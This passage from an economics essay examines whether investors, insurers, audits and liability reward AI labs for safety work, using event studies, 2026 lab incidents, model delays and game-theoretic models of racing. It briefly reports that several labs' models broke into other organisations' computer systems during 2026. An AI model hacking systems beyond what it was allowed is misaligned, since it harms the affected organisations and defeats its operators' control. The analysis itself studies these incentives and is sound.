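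Whether insurers achieve this depends on the policyholder, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, for a few major developers. It would cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect this to happen unless the law requires labs to buy insurance.

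A mutual insurer would give labs a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. Trout would also bar labs from relying on a pure captive, an insurer that the lab itself owns. Investors should ignore a captive's premium because the lab could set it at whatever level looked good. With only one insurer, though, investors would get only one estimate of each lab's risk, and no competitor would have a reason to correct it.

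No insurer yet offers a market price that investors could look up for the most serious AI accidents. Anthropic has warned that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to get insurance, according to International Business Times Australia, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Insurers might refuse to cover any loss of that size, however careful the lab, so a refusal wouldn't show that they had inspected Anthropic and found it unsafe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. An insurer that can lose at most $300 million has little reason to study how a company worth over a trillion dollars might cause a catastrophe.

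In nuclear power, insurers cover part of such a risk and inspect for it. US nuclear plant operators insure their property through a mutual that bases its premiums partly on safety ratings from an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so badly run plants cost more to insure. But the institute keeps its ratings confidential, partly so that plant staff will speak openly to its inspectors. If AI labs copied this arrangement, they might well become safer, but outside investors still wouldn't know which labs were careful.

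## How investors have responded to safety incidents and delays

A public safety rating gives a lab a financial reason to be careful only if it leads investors to pay more for the lab's shares or lend to it at lower interest rates. Investors had plenty of safety news to act on in 2026, when four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back new models.

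### How an event study works

Economists usually measure investors' reaction to news with an event study. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, use this to predict the return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from what actually happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* is the shares' usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and *b* is how strongly they follow the market. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 2. If the shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −3%.

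A single abnormal return is weak evidence because shares move every day for other reasons, so researchers average over many similar events. They usually want the average to be at least twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the unexplained daily moves divided by the square root of the number of events. If a company's unexplained moves are typically 1.5% a day, three events are enough to detect an average reaction of 2%. If they are typically 8%, 64 events are needed.

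*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with random dates in the same year, and repeated the analysis without one, two or three of the releases. The falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

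Investors seem to take AI progress seriously, but it is hard to say what they expect from it. In the simplest model, fear of extinction should raise yields, because people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save. The fall in yields could mean that investors became less afraid, that they expected slower growth, or several other things, and Andrews and Farboodi don't claim to know which.

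Investors' responses to safety news at the AI labs are much harder to study. New investors set OpenAI's valuation in March and again in November, so a single change in valuation combines the effects of every incident, product and revenue report in between. Anthropic has had a daily share price only since 19 November. Alphabet and Meta have had one for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious AI incident might not noticeably change their share prices.

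Even with perfect data, abnormal returns would not show whether investors fear that AI will kill everyone. Suppose a lab's shares will be worth 100 and an index fund 50 if humanity survives, and both will be worthless if it doesn't. If investors raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from zero to 10%, the shares fall to 90 and the fund to 45. Both have lost 10%, so the abnormal return is zero for shares that normally move in line with the market. Andrews and Farboodi prove a general version of this result, in which the ratio of two assets' prices depends only on futures where money still matters to somebody.

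### The incidents and the prices around them

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. On 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google said that Gemini had got into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and again in September.

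Investors nevertheless valued OpenAI more highly after the incidents than before them. The March round had valued the company at $852 billion. By mid-September, investors were offering $1.2 trillion and OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). In late October, when GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* still reported an expected valuation of $1.2 trillion. The first money arrived in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The incidents may have kept the price from rising further, but the published figures don't show whether shelving the model reduced what investors would pay.

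SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, was the closest listed substitute for OpenAI shares. Its shares closed down 10.7% on Monday 14 September, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called over the weekend for slower AI development. Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* quotes Yugo Tsuboi, a strategist at Daiwa Securities, on the "worry that OpenAI's value may not be as high as previously expected". During the day the shares had been on course for their steepest fall since late June, so SoftBank's investors had reacted less strongly to the news about Hugging Face than to the prospect of a slowdown.

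Shareholders were also worried about SoftBank's growing debts, the possible delay to OpenAI's listing, and the security breaches themselves, according to Mint. Lenders were less nervous. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, reported a day later that SoftBank had secured a larger loan than the $10 billion it was seeking. Lenders should care more about accidents than shareholders do, because they share in the losses but not in the growth. However, they had probably settled most of the loan's terms before the weekend.

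Anthropic's expected valuation fell twice before its listing. In mid-October, some investors lowered their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* attributes this to the company's latest results and the rising cost of financing AI. Revenue had grown 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Income Magazine's *Investitorii reduc estimările privind evaluarea Anthropic la listarea pe bursă* reports that in early November investors told CNBC the valuation might be only $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The Nasdaq had just fallen more than 5% in a day, on fears that the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections would bring limits on data centres.

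That fall came on 5 November, the same day METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Even if Anthropic had already been listed, nobody could have separated the effects of the two events on its share price.

| 2026 | Safety news | What investors did | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Amodei and Altman had called for slower development | SoftBank's shares fell 10.7% | The slowdown calls, SoftBank's debts, OpenAI's later listing |
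| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept valuing OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion | None |
| 15 October | None that day | Cut Anthropic's expected valuation to $1.5 trillion | Slower revenue growth, cost of financing AI |
| Early November | METR's reports on Anthropic | Cut it again, to $1–1.25 trillion | Falling technology shares |
| 18 November | Scientists called Anthropic unsafe | Paid $83 a share, above the advertised range | Strong demand |
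| 30 November | Anthropic delayed a training run | Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% | Recovery in AI shares |

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic set its offering price at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a group of scientists published a statement the same day calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The shares opened the next day at $111.50. Buyers either hadn't noticed the statement, had already taken such criticism into account, or didn't think it affected what the shares were worth.

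Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17 and lost 8.5% on the second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Nvidia shares jump in premarket trading as AI stocks rebound* describes that week as the Nasdaq's worst since 2020, with Nvidia also in turmoil after its chief executive was removed. Anthropic fell below $74 on 25 November, then rose 11% on 27 November to $91.88. finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (2026) links that rise to renewed interest in AI shares generally. None of these accounts attributes a move to a safety incident.

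### What investors can learn from a delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, or later if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. At first sight, investors seemed to be rewarding a sacrifice for safety.

A rough event study makes this much less convincing. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, but Alphabet gained more than 7%, the data-centre company CoreWeave almost 9% and its competitor Nebius 6.6%. If Anthropic would otherwise have risen about as much as those three, roughly 8 percentage points of its gain remain unexplained. But its shares had moved by 8.5% and 11% on two of the previous five trading days without any such announcement, so a move of 8 points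 is not unusual.

There was also other good news. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and the company's addition to share indexes that many funds have to follow. It counts the delay as bad news. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) cites the investment website Motley Fool, which thought investors welcomed the delay because it eased their worries about regulation, but that it wasn't what moved the price. Some investors may also have expected the delay, since the prospectus had already mentioned a delayed training run, possibly for the same model.

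A delay can be a good signal if careful labs benefit more from the extra time than careless ones. Suppose a six-week delay costs the insiders of the example lab 5. A careful lab uses the time to cut its accident risk by ten percentage points, which adds 10 to its value and 3 to the insiders' 30% stake, so the delay costs them only 2 overall. A careless lab wouldn't know how to use the time, so its insiders would lose the full 5. If the investors' response is worth between 2 and 5 to the insiders, only careful labs will delay. But a lab whose model isn't ready loses nothing by waiting, so it will claim to be waiting for safety reasons however small the reward.

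Models are often delayed for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2024 Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 by the end of the year, but Amodei later said only that it would come at some point. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked the delay to technical difficulties across the industry. If Anthropic had blamed the delay on safety concerns, outsiders would have had no way to check.

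It is harder to tell whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, but such behaviour also puts customers off, so a lab that cared only about revenue might have delayed the model too. OpenAI also knew that further incidents would bring more attention from officials, including the attorneys general who had approved its reorganisation.

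Anthropic's delay in November looks more like a real sacrifice. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, mainly from teams that train and run its models. A lab struggling to finish its next model would be unlikely to take people off training. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to get a better price for them.

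On the other hand, some of this work protects Anthropic's trade secrets, which any company would want to do. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that called for new laws, including a power to block the training of unsafe models. That proposal is easier to defend if his own company has just shown that it can wait. Investors who bought at the offering price hoping for rapid growth learned of the January date only after they had bought.

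The most persuasive example is an older and much shorter delay. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the soon-to-be-released Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He was close to completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says he postponed the release for further tests. After nearly a week the team concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared. The delay did the company little harm, but Amodei couldn't have known that when he ordered it. Bloomberg's account appeared months later, so he probably didn't order the delay to impress the investors in that round.

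### What analysts count

Analysts at banks and research firms who estimate what shares are worth mention safety in their notes, but apparently don't put a number on its value. Patrick Walravens of Citizens listed Anthropic's practice of building safety into its models among his reasons for a price target of $125, and named past cases of unintended model behaviour as a risk. But *Die Mega-Bullen sind los* (2026) explains that his target, like that of Melius Research, rests on revenue forecasts.

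Most of the other analyst notes say even less about safety. Mint's *Anthropic has a path to be the next Apple* reports that analysts at Baird included "government, security" in a list of fears about AI and counted Anthropic's habit of releasing new models as a strength. An investor who agreed with them would see a delay as bad news. According to TVN24's *Ryzyka są wyjątkowo duże". Akcje Anthropic w dół*, Canaccord and Oppenheimer both named competition and spending commitments as the main risks. Two analysts at Hedgeye published opposite views of the shares, valuing them at $59 and $92. Mint's *Anthropic’s Stock Sparks Rare Divide Inside One Wall Street Firm* describes their disagreement over data-centre financing and demand for Claude and does not mention accidents.

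Accounting for safety might not change an analyst's valuation much. If safety work cut the chance of Anthropic's shares becoming worthless by one percentage point, it would add a little over $1 to a share priced at $106, while the 14 price targets in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) range from $90 to $300.

### Safety, growth or legal risk

Even a clear price reaction to safety news could have several causes. Suppose a delay costs a lab 3 in lost sales but saves it 5 in expected accident losses and 2 by making strict regulation less likely. The lab's value rises by 4. It would also rise by 4 if the delay did nothing for safety but saved the lab 7 by making strict regulation less likely.

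Other companies' share prices can help distinguish between these explanations. Milder regulation would help every lab, and lost sales at one lab would help its competitors, but a lower risk of accidents at one lab should mainly help that lab. This comparison is harder to make for Anthropic because its best-known listed competitor, Alphabet, also owns a large stake in it and sells it computing power.

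A share price might even rise because the news was alarming. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models people who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. For such investors, an incident that revealed unexpected capabilities could make the shares more attractive. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns that one of its propositions is wrong as stated, so this is better treated as a possibility than as a finding.

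Older research on corporate misconduct gives a clearer reason to expect weak reactions. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental rules, but only about as much as they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. By contrast, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that companies that misstated their accounts lost several times more through damaged reputation than through legal penalties. A likely explanation is that people who deal with a company change their behaviour when the company harms them, but not when it harms strangers. Most of the organisations that AI models hacked in 2026 were strangers in this sense. If the same pattern holds for labs, shareholders will react to such incidents mainly when they expect the lab to face legal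 costs.

The most relevant large study of AI itself is more encouraging, but it concerns a different kind of company. In *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the text of 2.9 million patents for AI designed to support workers, with attention to ethics and transparency. They compared the results with share-price movements at listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2023, using 16,461 observations. Companies with more such patents had lower idiosyncratic risk, meaning their shares moved less for reasons specific to the company. The link was stronger where executives owned more shares, which fits the theory that insiders with larger stakes take more care.

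Liu and colleagues interpret this as investors responding to responsible AI. But companies that file such patents may simply be better run, and the study's statistical matching can correct only for differences recorded in the data. A lab that wanted to fund safety work by selling shares would also need a higher share price, not just a steadier one.

### What green bonds can teach

Green bonds are the best-studied case of companies trying to prove good conduct that investors can't easily see. A company borrows money and promises to spend it on environmental projects, usually with no penalty for breaking that promise. Caroline Flammer's event study *Corporate Green Bonds* (2021) found that issuers' shares gained an average of 0.49% more than expected from five trading days before the bond announcement to ten days after.

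Flammer also checked whether the companies kept their word. They later had better environmental ratings and lower emissions than similar companies that issued ordinary bonds, and they attracted more long-term and environmentally minded shareholders. They didn't pay lower interest, so cheaper borrowing doesn't explain the gain in share price. That gain was significant only for bonds that an independent third party had certified, which suggests that outside evaluators may help make AI labs' claims believable.

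Later studies found different price reactions. Dragon Yongjun Tang and Yupu Zhang found a gain of about 1.4% in an international sample, while Martin Lebelle, Souad Lajili Jarjir and Syrine Sassi found a small loss. Event studies are very sensitive to wrong dates, so it matters that Jitendra Aswani and Shivaram Rajgopal collected the announcement dates of US green bonds by hand and found no significant reaction. *Green Bonds: New Label, Same Projects* (2024), by Pauline Lam and Jeffrey Wurgler, raises a more basic doubt by estimating that only 2% of the money from US corporate and municipal green bonds started projects with clearly new green features. Most of the rest refinanced old debt or continued existing work. An AI lab might similarly relabel product training as safety.

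If investors reacted to a lab's safety announcement as strongly as Flammer found for green bonds, a company worth $1.5 trillion would gain about $7 billion, which might fund a good deal of safety work. But with unexplained daily moves of 8%, a study would need more than 1,000 announcements to detect the reaction. Investors could therefore be rewarding safety without anyone being able to prove it, including the lab's managers, who see the same prices.

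### Votes and surveys

Shareholders can also express their views by voting. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5%, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. These are high figures for proposals that management opposed, but the proposals asked for disclosure, which costs shareholders very little, and dealt mainly with misinformation, jobs and creative work. A vote on whether to delay a profitable model would be a much better test of whether investors will accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

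Surveys have the same weakness. In PwC's *Global Investor Survey 2023*, which covered 345 investors and analysts, 84% saw at least a moderate risk that companies using AI lacked adequate governance and controls. But 61% also said it was very or extremely important for companies to adopt AI faster. People can sincerely hold both views, and the survey didn't require them to choose between stronger governance and faster adoption.

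Votes at Anthropic will be hard to interpret because the founders hold 50.1% of them. If the founders oppose a safety proposal that 60% of the other votes support, it will fail with about 30% of the total vote.

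## Whether signalling leads to efficient safety investment

Even if investors always paid more for careful labs, labs might still do too little safety work, or the wrong kind. A lab invests efficiently when one more dollar of safety work prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The efficient amount depends on whether the standard counts gains and losses to everyone or only to insiders and investors, because the harm to everyone can be many times the harm to the lab's owners.

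### What proof costs a lab and its investors

The audit described earlier leaves the insiders of the example lab with 78. They would have 82 if investors could see the safety work and 70 if nobody could prove anything, so the audit recovers 8 of the 12 they would otherwise lose, or two thirds.

If labs can't change how careful they are, signalling costs them money overall without making any of them safer. Suppose there are 100 labs, half of them careful, and an audit that costs a careful lab 4 and that no careless lab would buy. Without the audit, every lab sells for 80. With it, careful labs sell for 90 and gain 6 each after paying the auditor, while careless labs sell for 70 and lose 10 each. Together the labs lose 200, the total cost of the audits. Signalling could still help by directing investment to careful labs, which could then raise more and grow faster than careless ones.

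Careful labs that can't afford to signal also lose. Suppose 20 of the 50 careful labs don't have the cash for the audit. Investors then see 70 labs without an audit, 20 of them careful, and pay 75.7 for each. Those 20 labs would have sold for 80 if audits didn't exist. A lab that relies on retention has a similar problem. If it needs more than the 54 it can credibly raise that way, it gives up the safety work, and the lab and its investors lose the full gain of 12.

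Signalling can also draw effort away from useful work that outsiders can't see. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If he rewards her for those tasks, she spends less time on the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging curiosity. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be better than rewarding only the measurable tasks.

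Suppose the example lab has ten safety researchers, and the accident risk is lowest, at 10%, when five test models and five study how the models work. An auditor can count tests but can't judge the research, so he passes only labs with at least eight people on testing. If moving three researchers to testing raises the risk to 16%, a lab that passes is worth 84 instead of 90. The lab would still move them, because 84 − 8 − 4 = 72 is better than the 70 it would get with no proof. The lab would then be more dangerous than it needed to be, even though the audit was honest and investors paid an accurate price.

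Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A lab could do this with separate teams for testing and research, though its managers could still move money from one to the other. Auditors who could judge the research would help more, but few people have the expertise.

### Harm to people who own no shares

So far an accident has cost only the lab's owners. Suppose it also does 200 of harm to other people, and that the safety work costs the lab 30. The work still cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, so it is worth 0.2 × 300 = 60 to everyone but only 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the owners. Society gains 60 − 30 = 30 if the lab does the work. But even with perfect signalling, investors will pay only 90 − 30 = 60 for a lab that proves it has done the work and 70 for one that proves it hasn't, so the owners lose 10 by doing it.

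Secrecy can protect a lab that does safety work because its leaders care about strangers. If one lab in ten is like this, investors who can't tell the labs apart pay 69 for each. A reliable audit would cut the caring lab's price from 69 to 60. Investors could fairly object to the secrecy, though, since the lab would be spending their money on other people without telling them.

The conflict arises only when the work costs between 20 and 60. Owners want any work that costs less than 20, so signalling can help them get it. Work that costs more than 60 isn't worth doing even when the benefits to everyone are counted.

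Most labs choose how much safety work to do, not just whether to do it. Suppose every 8 that the company spends cuts the remaining risk to a third, so that spending 8 lowers it from 30% to 10% and spending 16 lowers it to 3.3%. After spending *s*, the risk is

0.3 × (1/3)^(s/8)

Owners would want the lab to spend 10.3, which leaves a risk of 7.3%. At that point, another dollar of spending saves them a dollar and saves other people two. If everyone's losses count, the lab should spend 18.3, which lowers the risk to 2.4%. Even fully informed investors would fund only 10.3.

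Signalling could lead a lab to do more safety work than its owners would otherwise want if investors took the work as evidence of good management. Suppose that well-run labs are worth 15 more than badly run ones for reasons unrelated to accidents, and that the work costs insiders 30 at a well-run lab and 40 at a badly run one. A lab that does the work before a sale then sells for 105, which is the 70 a badly run lab would sell for without the work, plus 20 for the work and 15 for good management. The insiders of a well-run lab are left with 75, which is more than the 70 they would get if investors took the lab for a badly run one. The insiders of a badly run lab would be left with only 65, so they don't do the work. Society gets the extra safety work because investors value good management, and would lose it as soon as well-run labs found a cheaper way to prove they were well run, such as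 steady profits.

### How much society might want to spend

The harm of 200 is invented, and the real harm may be much larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much it would be worth paying to avoid an AI catastrophe. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a death risk of roughly 0.3%.

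In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety makes sense even if future generations count for nothing. The average across his simulations was 8%, according to DT Next. Jones's business school puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). If Anthropic's sample week in July was typical, its safety research used about $350 million of compute in the first half of 2026, so 1% of US GDP is more than 400 times that annual rate. Including salaries and other labs' spending would narrow the gap but hardly close it.

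Jones estimates what a society that valued everyone's life should spend on safety, which is very different from what a lab's shareholders would want it to spend. He also doesn't claim that labs could use that much money well. If another thousand safety researchers would achieve little, the right amount to spend is much smaller.

### When labs race each other

Competition can push safety investment below even what the owners want. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, and safety lowers the chance that building it ends in disaster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so the risk of disaster rises.

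Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they all keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. This could help explain why some lab leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

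In this model, giving every firm more money always brings the technology sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster when there are few firms, but raises the risk when there are many. Better signalling would help labs raise money, so it might increase the risk of disaster when many labs are competing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a race between three labs would turn out. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

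These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose how strongly labs compete so that they would race at the assumed speed. The model is more informative about why labs race. Each lab would slow down if it weren't afraid of losing the prize to a rival. At racing speed, another month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. A lab counts only a third of this, about 0.028, but that is still far more than the 0.0025 it would lose in delayed profits.

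Gan's common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs and ignores losses to anyone else. An investor with equal stakes in all three labs would therefore want the slower pace for purely financial reasons, while an investor in only one lab might want that lab to race. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is closer to having equal stakes than most shareholders are. But Amazon also profits from selling compute. In addition, an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law.

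A lab that can prove it is being careful might persuade its rivals to be careful too. The Harris School article says that competitors should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, which could leave all of them better off. But in Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the result is well short of what a rule binding everyone would achieve.

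In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without being required to. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms race if the risk is low, but keep capabilities in step with safety knowledge if it is high, because neither wants to lose everything. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

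Owners may be willing to race at a level of risk that most other people would not accept. Suppose profits grow 20% a year when both firms race, and 10% when both keep to the speed of safety. If racing adds a constant risk of disaster, the model implies that owners do better by slowing down only if that risk is above 10% a year. At a risk just below that, both firms would still prefer to race, even though a disaster within ten years would be more likely than not.

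Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Outside checks that a lab accepts to reassure investors might therefore help rivals trust each other. They could also have the opposite effect if they revealed that one lab was far ahead.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add that firms can release AI too late as well as too early. In their model, each of two firms either releases an AI at once or tests it first. The advantage of being first can lead both to release too early. But if testing reveals little and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's accidents. As the risk rises from low to high, the typical mistake changes from releasing too early to waiting too long.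 At very high risk, both firms rightly wait.

### Labs and the companies that build on their models

Much of a lab's revenue comes from businesses that build its models into their own products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms. The provider does some safety training and negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms then add their own training. Accidents such as bad advice or toxic answers cost the firms money. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

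The firms tend to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, which is good for that firm but adds little to the industry as a whole. With five firms that sell quite similar products, Tsoy's formulas can give a safety level 1.9 times the one that maximises industry profit. It is even 9% above the best level for the firms and their customers together, if harm to those customers from accidents doesn't count. (This assumes a substitutability of 0.8, where 1 would mean identical products, and that doubling the safety data halves the accident rate.)

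The provider's position is more like a frontier lab's, and the provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work helps every firm, but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. With equal bargaining power and a fixed subscription fee, it gets half, so it stops when another dollar of safety work would bring the industry two dollars. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates with it separately.

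*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak rule can make the final product less safe. The model has a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it. Suppose each point of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two split equally, and adding *x* points costs whoever adds them *x*². Without rules, each adds one point and earns 3.

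If the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.6, the developer can do no safety work and leave the specialist to reach that level alone. The developer then earns 3.2 instead of 3, but final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. A rule that also binds the developer avoids this. If the developer must reach 1.2 and the specialist 2.4, the product is safer than without any rule and each earns 3.36. Both gain because each one's safety work raises the other's revenue, a benefit that neither would otherwise take into account.

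Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the simplified costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer and the specialist agree how to split revenue before either does any work, so the developer earns nothing extra by leaving the specialist less to do. In Tsoy's, they negotiate afterwards, so the developer can charge more for a model that is already close to the legal standard. Tsoy's version seems closer to practice, because labs can revise their prices often.

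None of these models includes investors who can't see what a lab does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide capabilities from each other. Choi and colleagues describe work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger, so an ordinary tax on expected harm doesn't lead to the best outcome. The models show how far safety can fall short even when investors can see what a lab does. If they couldn't, the shortfall would probably be worse, but nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

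### The case that markets already reward safety

Defenders of the market could object that the example exaggerates the harm to outsiders, because many victims of an unsafe model would be paying customers. If customers bear 50 of the 200 in harm and know how risky the company is, they will pay up to 10 more for its products once it has done the safety work. The work is then worth 20 + 10 = 30 to the company, which covers the cost.

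Some evidence supports this view. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that big technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to set themselves apart from competitors. Catalini and colleagues expect products with certified results to win when unreliable AI output floods the market. In Tsoy's model, competing firms voluntarily do more safety work than is best for their industry.

However, customers, like investors, struggle to tell which labs are safe. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) compares the AI market to the used-car market, because suppliers can publicise their best test results and say little about limitations and safety risks. Similarly, sellers of healthy food label it voluntarily while sellers of unhealthy food often don't, and compulsory labels have changed what people buy. Customers can reward safety only if they have something like a trustworthy audit to identify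 the safe labs.

Catalini and colleagues also expect that companies in lightly regulated markets can often let other people bear the harm from early failures, and compete on speed until lawsuits or a collapse in reputation stops them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace.

The defenders are probably right about faults that hurt paying customers, such as an AI agent that deletes their files. They are much less convincing about an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, or a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Those victims can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, and the research on environmental violations described earlier suggests that harming strangers does little damage to a company's reputation.

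### Making labs pay for the harm

Governments can make a lab's owners bear more of the harm to outsiders. The table shows how much the company would gain from the safety work under several arrangements. The work costs 30 in each case, so a gain of 30 would just cover it.

| Arrangement | Gain to the company | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Nothing |
| Liability for 50, and the lab can pay | 20 + 10 = 30 | That the lab's model caused the harm |
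| Liability for 50, but the accident ruins the lab | 20 | The same, but there is nobody left to pay |
| Compulsory insurance for 50, at a price that reflects the risk | 20 + 10 = 30 | How careful the lab is |
| Compulsory insurance for 50, at one price for all labs | 20 | Nothing before an accident |
| Fine of 50 after a near miss | 20 + 10 = 30 | That a near miss happened |
| Subsidy of 10 for the work | 20 + 10 = 30 | That the lab did the work |

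Liability for a quarter of the harm is enough here because the work makes a payment of 50 less likely by 20 percentage points. Under strict liability, the lab pays even if it took reasonable care, so the court doesn't have to know how much safety work the lab did, while the insiders do know and have a reason to act on it. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, likewise calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again in a race to build general AI.

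Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains the main weakness of liability. Someone who can't pay for all the harm she might cause treats an accident as costing only what she owns, so she takes too little care. The example lab is worth nothing after an accident, so the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to what its owners already stand to lose. Liability works better for mid-range accidents, because a lab that was still worth 60 afterwards could pay the 50.

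Full liability could also make a firm too cautious about releasing models. In Choi and colleagues' model of a single firm, the firm's interests match society's when it pays for the same share of the total harm as it receives of the total benefit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would hold back some models that were worth releasing. This result is about when a firm releases a model, and doesn't show that a lab should do less safety work.

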